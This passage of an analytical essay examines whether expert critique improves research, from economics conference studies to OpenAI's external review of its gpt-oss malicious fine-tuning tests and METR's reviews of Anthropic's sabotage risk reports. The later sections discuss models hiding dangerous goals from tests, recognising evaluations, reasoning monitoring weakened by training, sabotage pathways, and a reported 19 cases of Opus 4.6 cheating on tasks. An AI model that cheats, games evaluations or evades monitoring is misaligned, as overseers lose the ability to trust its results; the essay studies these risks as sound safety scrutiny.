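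Their test can't fully rule out advertising, because people at the conference can spread news of a paper to people who stayed at home, who may then cite it. Their definition of maturation also includes encouragement as well as advice. An author who goes home feeling that the project is worth finishing may post the paper online without revising it. The only benefit the estimate mostly excludes is that of preparing the talk, because the authors had already done that.

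De Leon and McQuillin also looked at highly cited academics, who might be expected to give the best feedback. The chance of receiving a citation fell most, by 15.3 points, for papers in sessions where such academics were due both to present and to act as chair or discussant (the person who responds to the papers). The authors suggest that feedback from these academics made the difference. But in sessions where a highly cited academic was only chair or discussant, the fall was 8.1 points, slightly less than the 9.4 points in sessions with no highly cited academic. If expert feedback were the main cause, one would expect a larger fall in the sessions with a highly cited chair or discussant.

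Conferences also create working relationships. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used the same cancellation to study collaboration, and found that it made participants 16% less likely to write a paper with someone else from the meeting. The study did not find that participants later produced fewer papers, after adjusting for quality.

Cancelling a conference did harm, yet Minondo, Brown and, for the most part, Rose and Georg found no clear benefit from conferences. This is possibly because those three studies used mainly published papers, whereas the political scientists' papers were drafts, many of which never appeared anywhere. Only a study of drafts will pick up the effect of a conference that keeps a weak project from being abandoned. The outcomes also differ, since getting a first citation is much easier than reaching a better journal.

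The cancelled-conference estimate may also be too low. De Leon and McQuillin searched for each paper by its title and required the same list of authors. A paper that changed its title or gained a coauthor after the conference could therefore be missed and counted as having no citations. Papers that changed a lot in response to comments were among the most likely to be missed.

### Assigned discussants and a randomised trial

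At the Summer Institute of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, some papers have a discussant, who responds to the paper in front of the audience. This resembles the review of a safety case more than a seminar does, because one named expert has to read the whole document and criticise it. *Informal Intellectual Collaboration with Central Colleagues* (Georg, Rose and Opolot, 2017) treats the assignment of discussants as something like a natural experiment. It is a weaker natural experiment than a hurricane, since organisers may give the most promising papers to the most eminent discussants.

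In *Discussants*, Georg, Opolot and Rose (2019) compared papers of similar quality with and without a discussant. Papers with a discussant were more likely to reach a prestigious journal but did not receive more citations. Among papers with a discussant, both outcomes were better when the discussant had published more. The researchers saw this as support for a "quality channel", in which discussants improve the work.

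The published version, *Discussants* (Rose, Opolot and Georg, 2022), explains the results differently. Rose, Opolot and Georg again found that papers with a discussant reached better journals, and better ones still if the discussant had editorial experience. They now argued that discussants reduce "information asymmetries". An editor knows less about a paper than its author does, and a public assessment by a respected economist helps to close the gap. They found no evidence that discussants helped by spreading word of the paper.

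On this account, a discussant can get a paper into a better journal without changing it. The discussant's involvement acts more like a certificate than like maturation or advertisement in the ordinary sense. The 2019 result on citations fits this explanation quite well. A better journal usually brings more readers, so if the papers had also improved, they should have drawn more citations. In AI, an outside expert's approval could reassure a developer's board in the same way, whether or not the expert's comments had corrected anything.

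Random assignment would address the concern that papers that get help may differ from those that don't, and economists have tried it with people rather than papers. CeMENT, a mentoring programme for women early in their academic careers in economics, chose participants by lottery from its applicants, and senior economists commented on their drafts. As de Leon and McQuillin note, Blau and colleagues (2010) found that the programme affected participants' later publications and grant applications.

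Because the programme assigned places by lottery, this is the best evidence here that support from senior colleagues causes later success. But everyone who won a place also received career advice, encouragement and a network of mentors and peers, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of comments. Doing so would require giving two groups the same mentoring and commenting on only one group's drafts. The trial also measured publications and grants, which reflect a researcher's career rather than the quality of a particular draft.

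### How much of the association is causal

Some of the association between feedback and success is very probably causal. People who lost contact with colleagues because of a helpful scientist's death or the hurricane did less well afterwards, and neither event depended on the quality of their papers. The mentoring trial also suggests a causal effect.

Nobody has measured how much of Minondo's 43% is due to comments. These results cannot be used to estimate that share, because they concern other fields, other outcomes and more than just comments. His figure is more likely to be too high than too low, because promising papers attract more comments. However, a count of names is a crude measure of advice, and crude measures tend to understate a real effect.

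Much less is known about whether comments change a paper's content. These researchers all measured how journals, readers or funders received the work, but none compared a draft with the next version to record which results, methods or conclusions had changed. Such a comparison would show changes like the softer wording of Minondo's published abstract.

De Leon and McQuillin describe the ideal test of a conference as one in which the organisers select papers at random. Organisers could test written comments the same way, by collecting drafts, sending a random half to expert readers, and later asking people who do not know which drafts were sent to check the revised versions for errors. Until someone does this, the economics evidence gives reasonable support to the claim that contact with helpful colleagues makes research more successful, but very little to the claim that comments make its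 conclusions more accurate.

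## OpenAI's gpt-oss and 17 recommendations made before release

A review that OpenAI arranged in 2025 is much better documented than the comments on most economics papers. The company asked outside experts to criticise how it tested the safety of a new model, and both OpenAI and one of the reviewers later published accounts of what the experts recommended and how the company responded. The experts gave their advice before OpenAI released the model or ran its main experiments on it.

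OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and train it further, which is called fine-tuning. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025), published with the model on August 5, acknowledges that attackers could use fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals or make it better at causing harm. OpenAI therefore tried the attack itself, training versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and to score as highly as possible on tests of biology and cybersecurity skills. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this "malicious fine-tuning".

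OpenAI wanted to know whether such a model would reach "High" capability. Under its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model at that level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In biology and chemistry, a High model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Because attackers can train the safeguards out of an open-weight model, OpenAI would have found it very hard to justify releasing one with a High rating.

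### The rules of the review

OpenAI chose three reviewers: METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Daniel Kang, who has published research on AI and hacking. In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company explained why it asked them to criticise its methods rather than run the experiments themselves. Fine-tuning on this scale takes infrastructure and skills that few organisations outside the large AI companies have. This is a fair reason, though it left the reviewers dependent on OpenAI's own results. (SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model, but that was model evaluation and separate from the review.)

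The reviewers received:

- an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, with preliminary results for an older model, o4-mini
- a detailed description of the training data and tasks
- transcripts of the fine-tuned o4-mini taking the tests
- a one-hour question-and-answer session with the paper's authors

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b only after it had the recommendations. This was good timing, because an experiment is much easier to change before it is run. But it meant that the reviewers were commenting on a method and on results for a different model. METR does not mention any opportunity to comment on the gpt-oss results before the release.

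OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Recommendations had to concern additional tests or better ways of drawing out the model's dangerous abilities (elicitation). They also had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible for OpenAI to implement within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

Several important questions were outside METR's remit. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge:

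- whether to release the model's weights
- how capable the model was overall
- whether OpenAI had good reasons for its High threshold, as opposed to whether it had stated them clearly
- whether an attacker with more resources than OpenAI assumed could make the model dangerous

The last exclusion matters because Wallace and colleagues already assumed a capable attacker, with machine learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the result for others to build on. The review did not cover such a company, which might have no bad intentions.

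The final guidelines covered only recommendations on how to measure the danger better, but an earlier version had also covered mitigations, meaning ways to reduce the risk. METR made one recommendation on mitigations, which it rated as low priority, and OpenAI did not adopt it.

### Counting the recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. It later checked them against the published paper and counted how many OpenAI had implemented.

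| Kind of recommendation | High-urgency items implemented | Other items implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Mitigations | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 |

METR's figures add up to eight implemented recommendations out of 17, but METR reports that OpenAI counted nine. The difference is very probably the request for clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR considers only partially addressed and leaves out of its total.

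OpenAI reports 22 recommendations from the three reviewers combined. It acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as high-urgency. These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22, the other two reviewers made only five between them, yet six of the 12 high-urgency items would have to be theirs. Most likely, some recommendations overlapped and OpenAI merged them. A merged item that METR considered less urgent could then count as high-urgency because another reviewer had marked it that way.

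On either count, OpenAI was far more likely to act on the urgent recommendations than on the others. A random choice of eight of METR's 17 recommendations would include at least five of the six urgent ones only about 4% of the time. OpenAI may have followed METR's priorities, or the urgent recommendations may have been easier to implement.

| METR's high-urgency request | OpenAI's response | What changed |
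|---|---|---|
| Run more checks on ProtocolQA, a biology test | Corrected the test and reran all models | The experiment |
| Train the model on material more like ProtocolQA | Added lab procedures containing deliberate errors | The experiment |
| Show how scores rise with more computing time per question | Published a plot for one biology test | The reporting |
| State what resources a less well-equipped attacker would have | Described the assumed attacker | The reporting |
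| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse | Mostly the reporting |
| Give clear criteria for High capability and justify using ProtocolQA | Justified ProtocolQA but did not publish criteria | Part of the reporting |

Two of the six requests led to changes in the experiment itself. The other four mainly helped readers understand and check it, which is also useful but could not have changed the result.

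### Correcting the ProtocolQA test

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Each of the 108 questions in OpenAI's version describes a common published procedure with an error in it and the failed outcome, and asks the model how to fix it. METR concentrated on this test because o3, an earlier OpenAI model close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on OpenAI's three other biology tests but fell short of it on ProtocolQA. Any argument that a model was below High therefore depended heavily on its ProtocolQA result.

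METR asked for additional checks, and an earlier version of the test turned out to have overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI fixed the problems and reran every model. It also mentions rerunning o3 with certain websites blocked, so part of the problem may have been that models looked up published answers. On the corrected test, all the models scored below the median expert's 42%.

In response to the reviewers, OpenAI also gave gpt-oss-120b extra training in finding errors in lab procedures and added a test, TroubleshootingBench, based on procedures that are not available online. A model can't do well on this test by remembering a published answer. Every model again scored below OpenAI's benchmark of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts.

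Correcting the test lowered the models' scores, which made them look safer, but the extra training gave gpt-oss-120b a better chance of matching the experts, which would have undermined OpenAI's conclusion. The model still fell short, so the conclusion is more credible than it would have been without the review. These two changes are the best evidence in this case that critique made a developer's evidence more accurate, although the error it exposed had exaggerated the danger rather than hidden it.

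OpenAI says it implemented a recommendation to explain its expert baselines more clearly, but the baseline for ProtocolQA is still unclear. The model card gives 54% as the "consensus" expert score, while Wallace and colleagues give it as the 80th percentile of experts. These are different measures, because a consensus score normally means the score of the answers most experts agree on.

### The missing criteria for "High"

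METR's other major request was for OpenAI to explain how it decides that a model has reached High capability, for instance which expert baselines the model would have to beat. OpenAI explained that it used ProtocolQA because the test measured the ability to detect errors, which its other tests did not cover, but it did not publish criteria for the rating. It told METR that it decides through "a holistic process" in which it also considers threat models and available safeguards.

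METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds it had set before seeing the results. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds that they do not change for each new model. As a compromise, it suggests that they update the thresholds regularly but show them to the public or to outside reviewers before any test that uses them.

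Such a threshold is part of what "safe enough" means in a safety case. Without it, an outsider can check every test score but not the step from the scores to the conclusion that the model is below High. Readers know only how OpenAI rated particular models. It rated o3 below High, and in July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

Wallace and colleagues argued that gpt-oss-120b was below High because o3 was below High and the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did not score much better. On their main biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. But if OpenAI had rated o3 too leniently, the comparison would not show that gpt-oss-120b was below High. The reviewers could not test this because OpenAI did not share its criteria or ask them whether the criteria were valid.

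The limit of 14 business days probably made this outcome more likely. OpenAI rejected another recommendation, to remove ProtocolQA from the thresholds, partly on the grounds that broader changes to the criteria were "out of scope for this release". A company can correct a test in three weeks but would struggle to rethink its definition of dangerous capability in that time. However, OpenAI could have disclosed the thresholds it already had.

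### What an adoption rate measures

An adoption rate is the share of recommendations that a developer implements. It is an attractive measure of critique because it is simple and, unlike a count of commenters, shows whether the developer acted in response. OpenAI's rate was about half by both its own count and METR's.

But the adoption rate depends heavily on what the developer asks for. OpenAI asked for changes it could make in 14 business days, which ruled out anything slower. A company that asks only for quick changes can adopt nearly all of them and leave its largest problems unfixed. Reviewers can also affect the rate by splitting one large objection into several small ones or by recommending changes they expect the developer to accept.

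The measure also gives every recommendation the same weight. Rerunning all the models on a corrected test counts as one item, and so does a paragraph stating who the attacker is. METR's count includes the plot that OpenAI provided for a single biology test, although METR had asked for plots covering both biology and cybersecurity. (Wallace and colleagues do plot how cybersecurity scores change with more attempts, which may be the rest of the answer.)

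Sometimes a developer is right to refuse. OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting three high-urgency recommendations, which presumably came from SecureBio or Kang because METR considers all six of its own at least partially addressed:

- One called for a method in which the model produces several attempts and selects the best, applied to every test. OpenAI expected little benefit. Wallace and colleagues tried a version of this in cybersecurity and gained no more than four percentage points.
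- Another was the proposal to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap.
- The third concerned a way of measuring how far open models could fill in for closed models that refuse to answer. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered nearly all of these harmless substitute questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

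These reasons are plausible, and accepting all three proposals would not obviously have improved the assessment. Publishing the reasons is arguably more useful than adopting more recommendations, because it lets outsiders judge each refusal.

Finally, a developer may adopt a recommendation to do something it would have done anyway. OpenAI lists the extra training on lab procedures as a response to the reviewers. Wallace and colleagues instead attribute it to their initial experiments, which had shown lab procedures to be the model's weakest area compared with experts. Both accounts can be true, since METR may have recommended something the researchers were already considering. Only a record of OpenAI's earlier plans could show whether it would have done the training without the review.

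### The decision to release

There is some evidence that the reviewed work influenced the release decision. METR's recommendations went to the researchers and to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leadership on safeguards. The group examined the testing and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues wrote in their 2025 abstract that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". This is a clearer link than Barrett and colleagues could find for the Google DeepMind safety case they reviewed.

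It is much harder to tell whether the critique changed the decision. OpenAI postponed the release in July 2025, a week before the planned date. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The release came a little over three weeks later, which would have been enough time for the 14 business days of changes. But neither METR nor OpenAI mentions the delay in its account of the review, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for it. OpenAI still released the model's weights, as planned.

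The reviewers' opinion of the release is also unknown. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised this soon after the model came out. He welcomed the review and thought OpenAI had chosen its experts reasonably. He guessed that they were mostly satisfied with the quality of the tests after OpenAI's changes. But he found it "unclear what the independent experts thought about the overall interpretation of the results", and he was not persuaded that the tests ruled out High capability. He put the chance that gpt-oss-120b would in retrospect meet the High threshold at perhaps 25%, and the chance for o3 at 35%. He still tentatively supported the release.

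Greenblatt's percentages are his own rough estimates, but his point about the experts is right. METR's account contains no endorsement of the conclusion, yet a reader who learns that three outside parties reviewed the testing could easily assume that they agreed with it. Asking each reviewer whether the evidence justified the conclusion would have taken far less than 14 business days.

### Confidentiality and the missing comparison

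METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve METR's account before publication. This amounts to a publication veto, a contractual power to block a review. The sample contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025 also require reviewers to get written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual accuracy. It offers to pay its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

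METR reports that this process did not change its conclusions, but METR did make one material edit. Its discussion of the request for clear criteria had described differences between the draft it reviewed and the published paper. OpenAI asked METR to remove that passage because the company treats the contents of drafts as confidential.

The removed passage concerned the one high-urgency request that OpenAI had only partly met, so readers can't tell whether the published paper is clearer or less clear about the thresholds than the draft was. They also can't measure how much the paper improved overall. They have to rely on lists of changes from OpenAI itself and from a reviewer that needed OpenAI's approval to publish. For Anthropic's risk reports, by contrast, readers can compare versions from before and after METR's comments.

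In OpenAI's favour, it let METR disclose the removal and criticise its secrecy about thresholds, so it did not use its veto to hide the disagreement. The comparison may yet become public. One of the sample contracts ends confidentiality after two years for information that is not a trade secret. If METR's agreement has a similar clause, the restriction on the draft could lapse in 2027.

Both versions of the paper are public, and their abstracts differ. In the version that appeared at a conference the following year, Wallace et al. (2026) replaced the statement about the decision to release the model with their belief that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The reason for the change is not public, as with Minondo's softened abstract.

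OpenAI has since proposed a broader role for outsiders. In September 2026 it published principles under which they would assess its safety cases directly, including whether the evidence is sound (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). Developers would get time to fix problems before the assessors publish, and could request redactions. In November it began a pilot programme with METR and three other organisations (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers considered the programme far short of what the company had promised. Giving developers time to fix problems before publication is good for safety, but it makes access to drafts more important, because a reader who sees only the corrected version may never learn what was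 wrong.

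## Anthropic's risk reports before and after METR's comments

METR has also reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments, and each time it reported how many of its objections remained after a revision. The models were already publicly available, so these reviews could not affect the decision to release them.

### The pilot report of October 2025

The first assessment was practice for the affirmative case about misalignment that Anthropic's policy would require for more capable models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage. They defined sabotage as actions that a model takes on its own, against its makers' intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They called the document a risk report because they were describing the level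 of risk rather than arguing that it fell within a limit set beforehand. This is candid, but it gives critics less to test, since nobody can show that a risk exceeds an unstated limit.

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report internally for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and METR reviewed it externally. Both groups saw evidence that Anthropic did not publish. Both agreed with the report's assessment of the overall level of risk but doubted some of the arguments for it.

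According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the official review began on August 20 and ended with a version of the report that METR received on October 26. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. Some of the final 12 were new, so Anthropic dealt with more objections than these totals suggest. A few METR staff had also commented informally on drafts before the official review began.

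The most important correction came from a question about facts missing from the report. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including some about the reasoning the model writes out before answering. Anthropic monitors this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing objectionable thoughts, the model may stop writing them without changing its behaviour, and monitoring then gives less reassurance. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

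Bowman and colleagues report that the drafting and the two reviews also supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models, meant to make the models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. These changes could help only later models, but they are the best evidence in the three reviews that critique changed something besides the document. Bowman and colleagues credit the drafting and both reviews together, so their account doesn't show how much METR contributed.

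METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. By publication, it had interviewed one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check on a company's account of itself, though most reviewers of such documents have done less.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 report

In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the company assessed a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again judged the risk "very low but not negligible". It examined eight pathways by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. A model could deliberately do poor work on safety research, for example, or plant flaws in code to help a later model, or distort decisions inside a government. Anthropic also made four general claims:

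1. Its training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
2. Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from those tests.
4. Opus 4.6 is too limited in long-term planning, and in reasoning that it does not write out, to do ambitious harm easily under Anthropic's safeguards.

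Claim 2 depends heavily on Claim 3, since a clean test result is reassuring only if the model could not have faked it.

METR assessed the original report in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and the revised one in a second review with the same title.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 10 | Anthropic publishes the report, shortly after the model's launch |
| February 11 | METR begins its official review |
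| February 25 | METR sends Anthropic a draft of its review |
| March 3 | Anthropic sends METR a revised report |
| March 4 | METR submits its reviews of both versions for Anthropic's approval |
| March 12 | METR publishes both reviews |

METR describes the version it received on February 11 as a draft, but the list of changes in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model dates the report's publication to February 10. The critique therefore began after both the model and the report were public.

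METR had good access. It read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of the Alignment Stress-Testing team's review. It also asked Anthropic to clarify or add information on more than two dozen points, some of which took several rounds of messages. METR considered the five redactions justified on balance, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside.

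### METR's grades and the count of issues

METR graded the report's main claims on three questions:

- Analytical rigor: does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic suitably confident in it?
- Adequacy of information: has Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, or could it easily settle a doubt by sharing more?
- Agreement: does METR think the claim is well supported, by the report or by other sources?

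METR also labelled each objection by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but, in METR's view, does not affect the key conclusion. A critical issue probably would affect it. METR found no critical issues in either version. It used a separate label for objections it dropped after Anthropic gave it information privately.

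After the revision, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones and one already resolved in private correspondence. The totals below count the items in each review.

| | February version | March version |
|---|---|---|
| Significant issues | 8 | 6 |
| Minor issues | 15 | 9 |
| Issues resolved by private correspondence | 3 | 2 |
| Claims METR agreed with | 9 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Claims METR mostly agreed with | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
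| Claims METR was uncertain about | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| METR's view of the overall conclusion | Agree | Agree |

Only the grades for Claim 1, on training methods, changed. METR had objected that Anthropic's argument mainly considered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although dangerous goals could also arise in other stages of training. METR dropped this objection in March and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree".

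Anthropic resolved two of the eight significant issues and six of the 15 minor ones. The lower rate for significant issues is weak evidence about Anthropic's priorities, because eight issues chosen at random from the 23 would include two or fewer significant ones about 40% of the time. OpenAI, by contrast, had mostly acted on the recommendations that METR considered urgent.

The kind of work each objection called for is a better explanation. Anthropic could have answered all eight of the removed significant and minor issues by rewriting. In two of the minor ones, for instance, METR objected that Anthropic had not explained the reasoning behind a sentence. Most of the significant issues that remained called for new evidence, and Anthropic returned its revision six days after receiving METR's draft. METR also made nine recommendations for further research and stronger safeguards, such as monitoring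 more of the model's coding work inside the company. All nine appear unchanged in the March review.

Anthropic could have addressed one of METR's remaining objections with very little new text. The pilot report listed an assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. METR wanted it restored because the argument about sabotage at other companies would be much weaker without it. Anthropic may have found this assumption harder to make by 2026, since it then expected some other frontier developers to use the model.

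### The dispute over evaluation awareness

METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If Opus 4.6 can tell a test from ordinary work, it could behave well in the test because it is safe or only because it notices the test. The objection is therefore an undercutting defeater of Anthropic's inference from Claim 2.

Anthropic had anticipated the problem. It admitted that many of its tests were recognisably unrealistic, but it had also studied real use of the model and generated many test scenarios afresh. It ran most of its important tests both with and without a technique meant to suppress the model's belief that it was being tested. On this basis it considered the risk "adequately managed" for a model of this ability.

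METR expected the model to recognise the scenarios as artificial anyway, and wanted Anthropic to investigate how often this happened and how it affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic had reported that recognising them had a "moderate effect", mainly on the model's willingness to go along with harmful requests. A moderate effect in one area is a reason to measure the others, so this finding supports METR's request more than Anthropic's confidence.

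In its own tests of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete, METR also found 19 attempts in which the model cheated, compared with five for its predecessor. METR warns that it ran the two sets of tests on different infrastructure and looked for cheating in different ways. It argued that Anthropic's assessment had missed some mild misbehaviour and might therefore have missed something worse, though it did not take the cheating as a sign of a hidden plan.

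Four of the six significant issues that remained were versions of this doubt about the tests. They concerned evaluation awareness, the chance of undetected misbehaviour, the overall strength of the case for Claim 3, and three pathways whose risk Anthropic had judged low partly because of the tests. The six issues therefore amount to about three separate weaknesses, which is a reason not to give the exact count much weight. METR was "uncertain" about Claim 3 in both versions.

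METR had also raised this objection before, listing evaluation awareness as a significant issue in the pilot review. At the time, it considered Opus 4's limited abilities a reason for less concern. Anthropic has since worked on making its tests more realistic, but two rounds of criticism had not led to the investigation METR wanted.

### An objection that METR removed

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to carry out complex sabotage without being caught. In one section of the February version, it cited mistakes the model made in testing, such as getting dates wrong, ignoring available tools and accidentally deleting files. In another, it reported that staff thought the model could not manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself.

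METR objected that neither section made clear which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. Without such a statement, no test result could contradict the argument. On one programming test, for example, Opus 4.6 made code run 427 times faster, well above the 300 times that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. A reader could not tell how close this brought the model to being able to commit sabotage.

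METR rated the issue as significant and asked for claims that a test could prove wrong, at least in principle. Anthropic might have written, for instance, that a certain pathway requires a model to complete week-long projects reliably and that Opus 4.6 usually fails at projects longer than a day. Critics could then challenge the requirement or test the model on two-day projects.

METR removed the issue after reading the March version, presumably because it found the new text clearer, but it did not describe what Anthropic had changed. In its March review, METR still made the broader complaint that there was "a relative lack of falsifiable predictions" about the long tasks that Opus 4.6 could perform. Anthropic may have explained what sabotage requires without predicting what the model could do, or METR may have carried the sentence over from its first review.

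### An objection that survived

Anthropic also wanted to show that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability, so those tests could no longer show that it lacked the ability. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

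METR pointed out that five of the 16 had first answered differently. Three had said such a replacement was likely within three months, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic then followed up with these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

A follow-up can legitimately correct misunderstandings, but METR worried that employees might feel pressure to change their answers. Even if nobody felt any pressure, contacting just the people who gave worrying answers could only move the result towards lower risk, because anyone who answered "unlikely" after misreading the question got no chance to correct it.

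METR rated the issue as minor, and it was still there in the March revision. Anthropic could easily have fixed at least the wording by reporting both the original and revised answers.

### The May 2026 review of automated research

The survey became much more important in METR's next review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader assessment from February, has a section on AI models that carry out research and development by themselves. Such models could speed up technical progress so much that they upset the balance of power between countries, or help AI systems with dangerous goals cause harm. Anthropic rated this risk as "very low", based primarily on the same survey of 16 employees.

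METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is much more critical than its earlier reviews. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It began work on March 6 and sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and two finished versions of the review on April 27. Four significant issues remain in the updated version:

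- The lowest answer that employees could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at zero.
- METR doubted that employees could judge such things accurately, especially for a model they had not used much. Its own earlier trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of surveys like this.
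- Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for other fields but gave no explicit argument that AI research would become dangerous first.
- Anthropic considered only *full* automation. If AI did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the overall direction, progress could still accelerate dangerously.

METR also listed the small sample, the follow-up and the wording of the survey as minor issues. In the survey's introduction, Anthropic told employees that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model needed the next level of safeguards. The heading above the key question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which might have encouraged people to agree.

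The small sample would be a problem even without these biases. If 15 randomly chosen employees all answer "unlikely", up to 18% of the workforce could still disagree, at the 95% confidence level (0.82 to the power of 15 is about 0.05).

The original version of the review raised two further issues. METR had learned that one of the five employees never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic considered it clear that this person had been answering a different question and counted them among those who did not believe the model met the threshold. The accurate result was 15 answers of "unlikely" and one missing answer. METR rated this issue as significant. The other issue was minor. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the tools used with the model, and Anthropic's report left out the word "modest".

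The missing answer shows what repeated questioning can uncover. METR itself had written in March that all five employees changed their answers to negative ones. It found the mistake only in a second review, after Anthropic had shared the survey questions and details of the follow-up. The correction made a factual statement more accurate but did not make the survey a better measure of risk.

METR removed both issues from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. When it released the two versions, METR (2026) said it would publish another review if the eventual changes materially affected its opinions. The count in this case therefore reflects a correction that METR expected but had not read.

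| Document reviewed | Significant issues, before and after | Minor issues, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 |
| Opus 4.6 report | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 |
| Section on automated research | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 |

The total fell by 48% for the pilot report, 35% for the Opus 4.6 report and 22% for the section on automated research. The pilot review lasted more than two months, which gave Anthropic more time to make changes. Three cases are too few to show that the extra time caused the larger drop, and the documents METR labeled were not all of the same kind. The weak survey was one minor issue in a long argument about sabotage, but it led to two significant issues when Anthropic's conclusion depended mainly on it.

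### METR as both critic and judge

METR raised the objections and then decided whether Anthropic had met them. This makes sense because a critic knows best what would answer its own criticism. But a critic who has spent weeks in friendly correspondence with a developer may be too easily satisfied, and knowing which version was the revised one may also have biased METR's judgment.

METR received the revised Opus 4.6 report on March 3 and submitted its updated review the next day. That was probably enough time to go through its list of objections, but hardly enough to reread the whole report for new problems. METR describes its updates as "mostly subtractive", as one would expect if it mainly checked its earlier objections. A blind comparison of the two versions by other experts would be more convincing.

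When METR (2026) announced its Opus 4.6 reviews, it recommended that readers use the review of the February version, which covers the report as METR originally received it. This advice makes sense for judging Anthropic's unaided work. It also fit the public report, which had not yet changed. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report with similar content, though not necessarily in the same words.

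The number of issues METR found is a poor guide to whether Anthropic's conclusion is accurate, because METR defines both minor and significant issues as ones that don't affect the key conclusion. METR would still have agreed that the risk was very low even if Anthropic had resolved none of the 23 issues in the February review. The fall from 23 issues to 15 is evidence of a better-argued document, but METR judged the conclusion separately.

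METR dropped one objection, about why the model had become more willing to help with safety research, because Anthropic privately explained the cause. That may have been the right decision, but readers can't check it without seeing the explanation. In another case, Anthropic added the missing information to its revised report, which was more useful.

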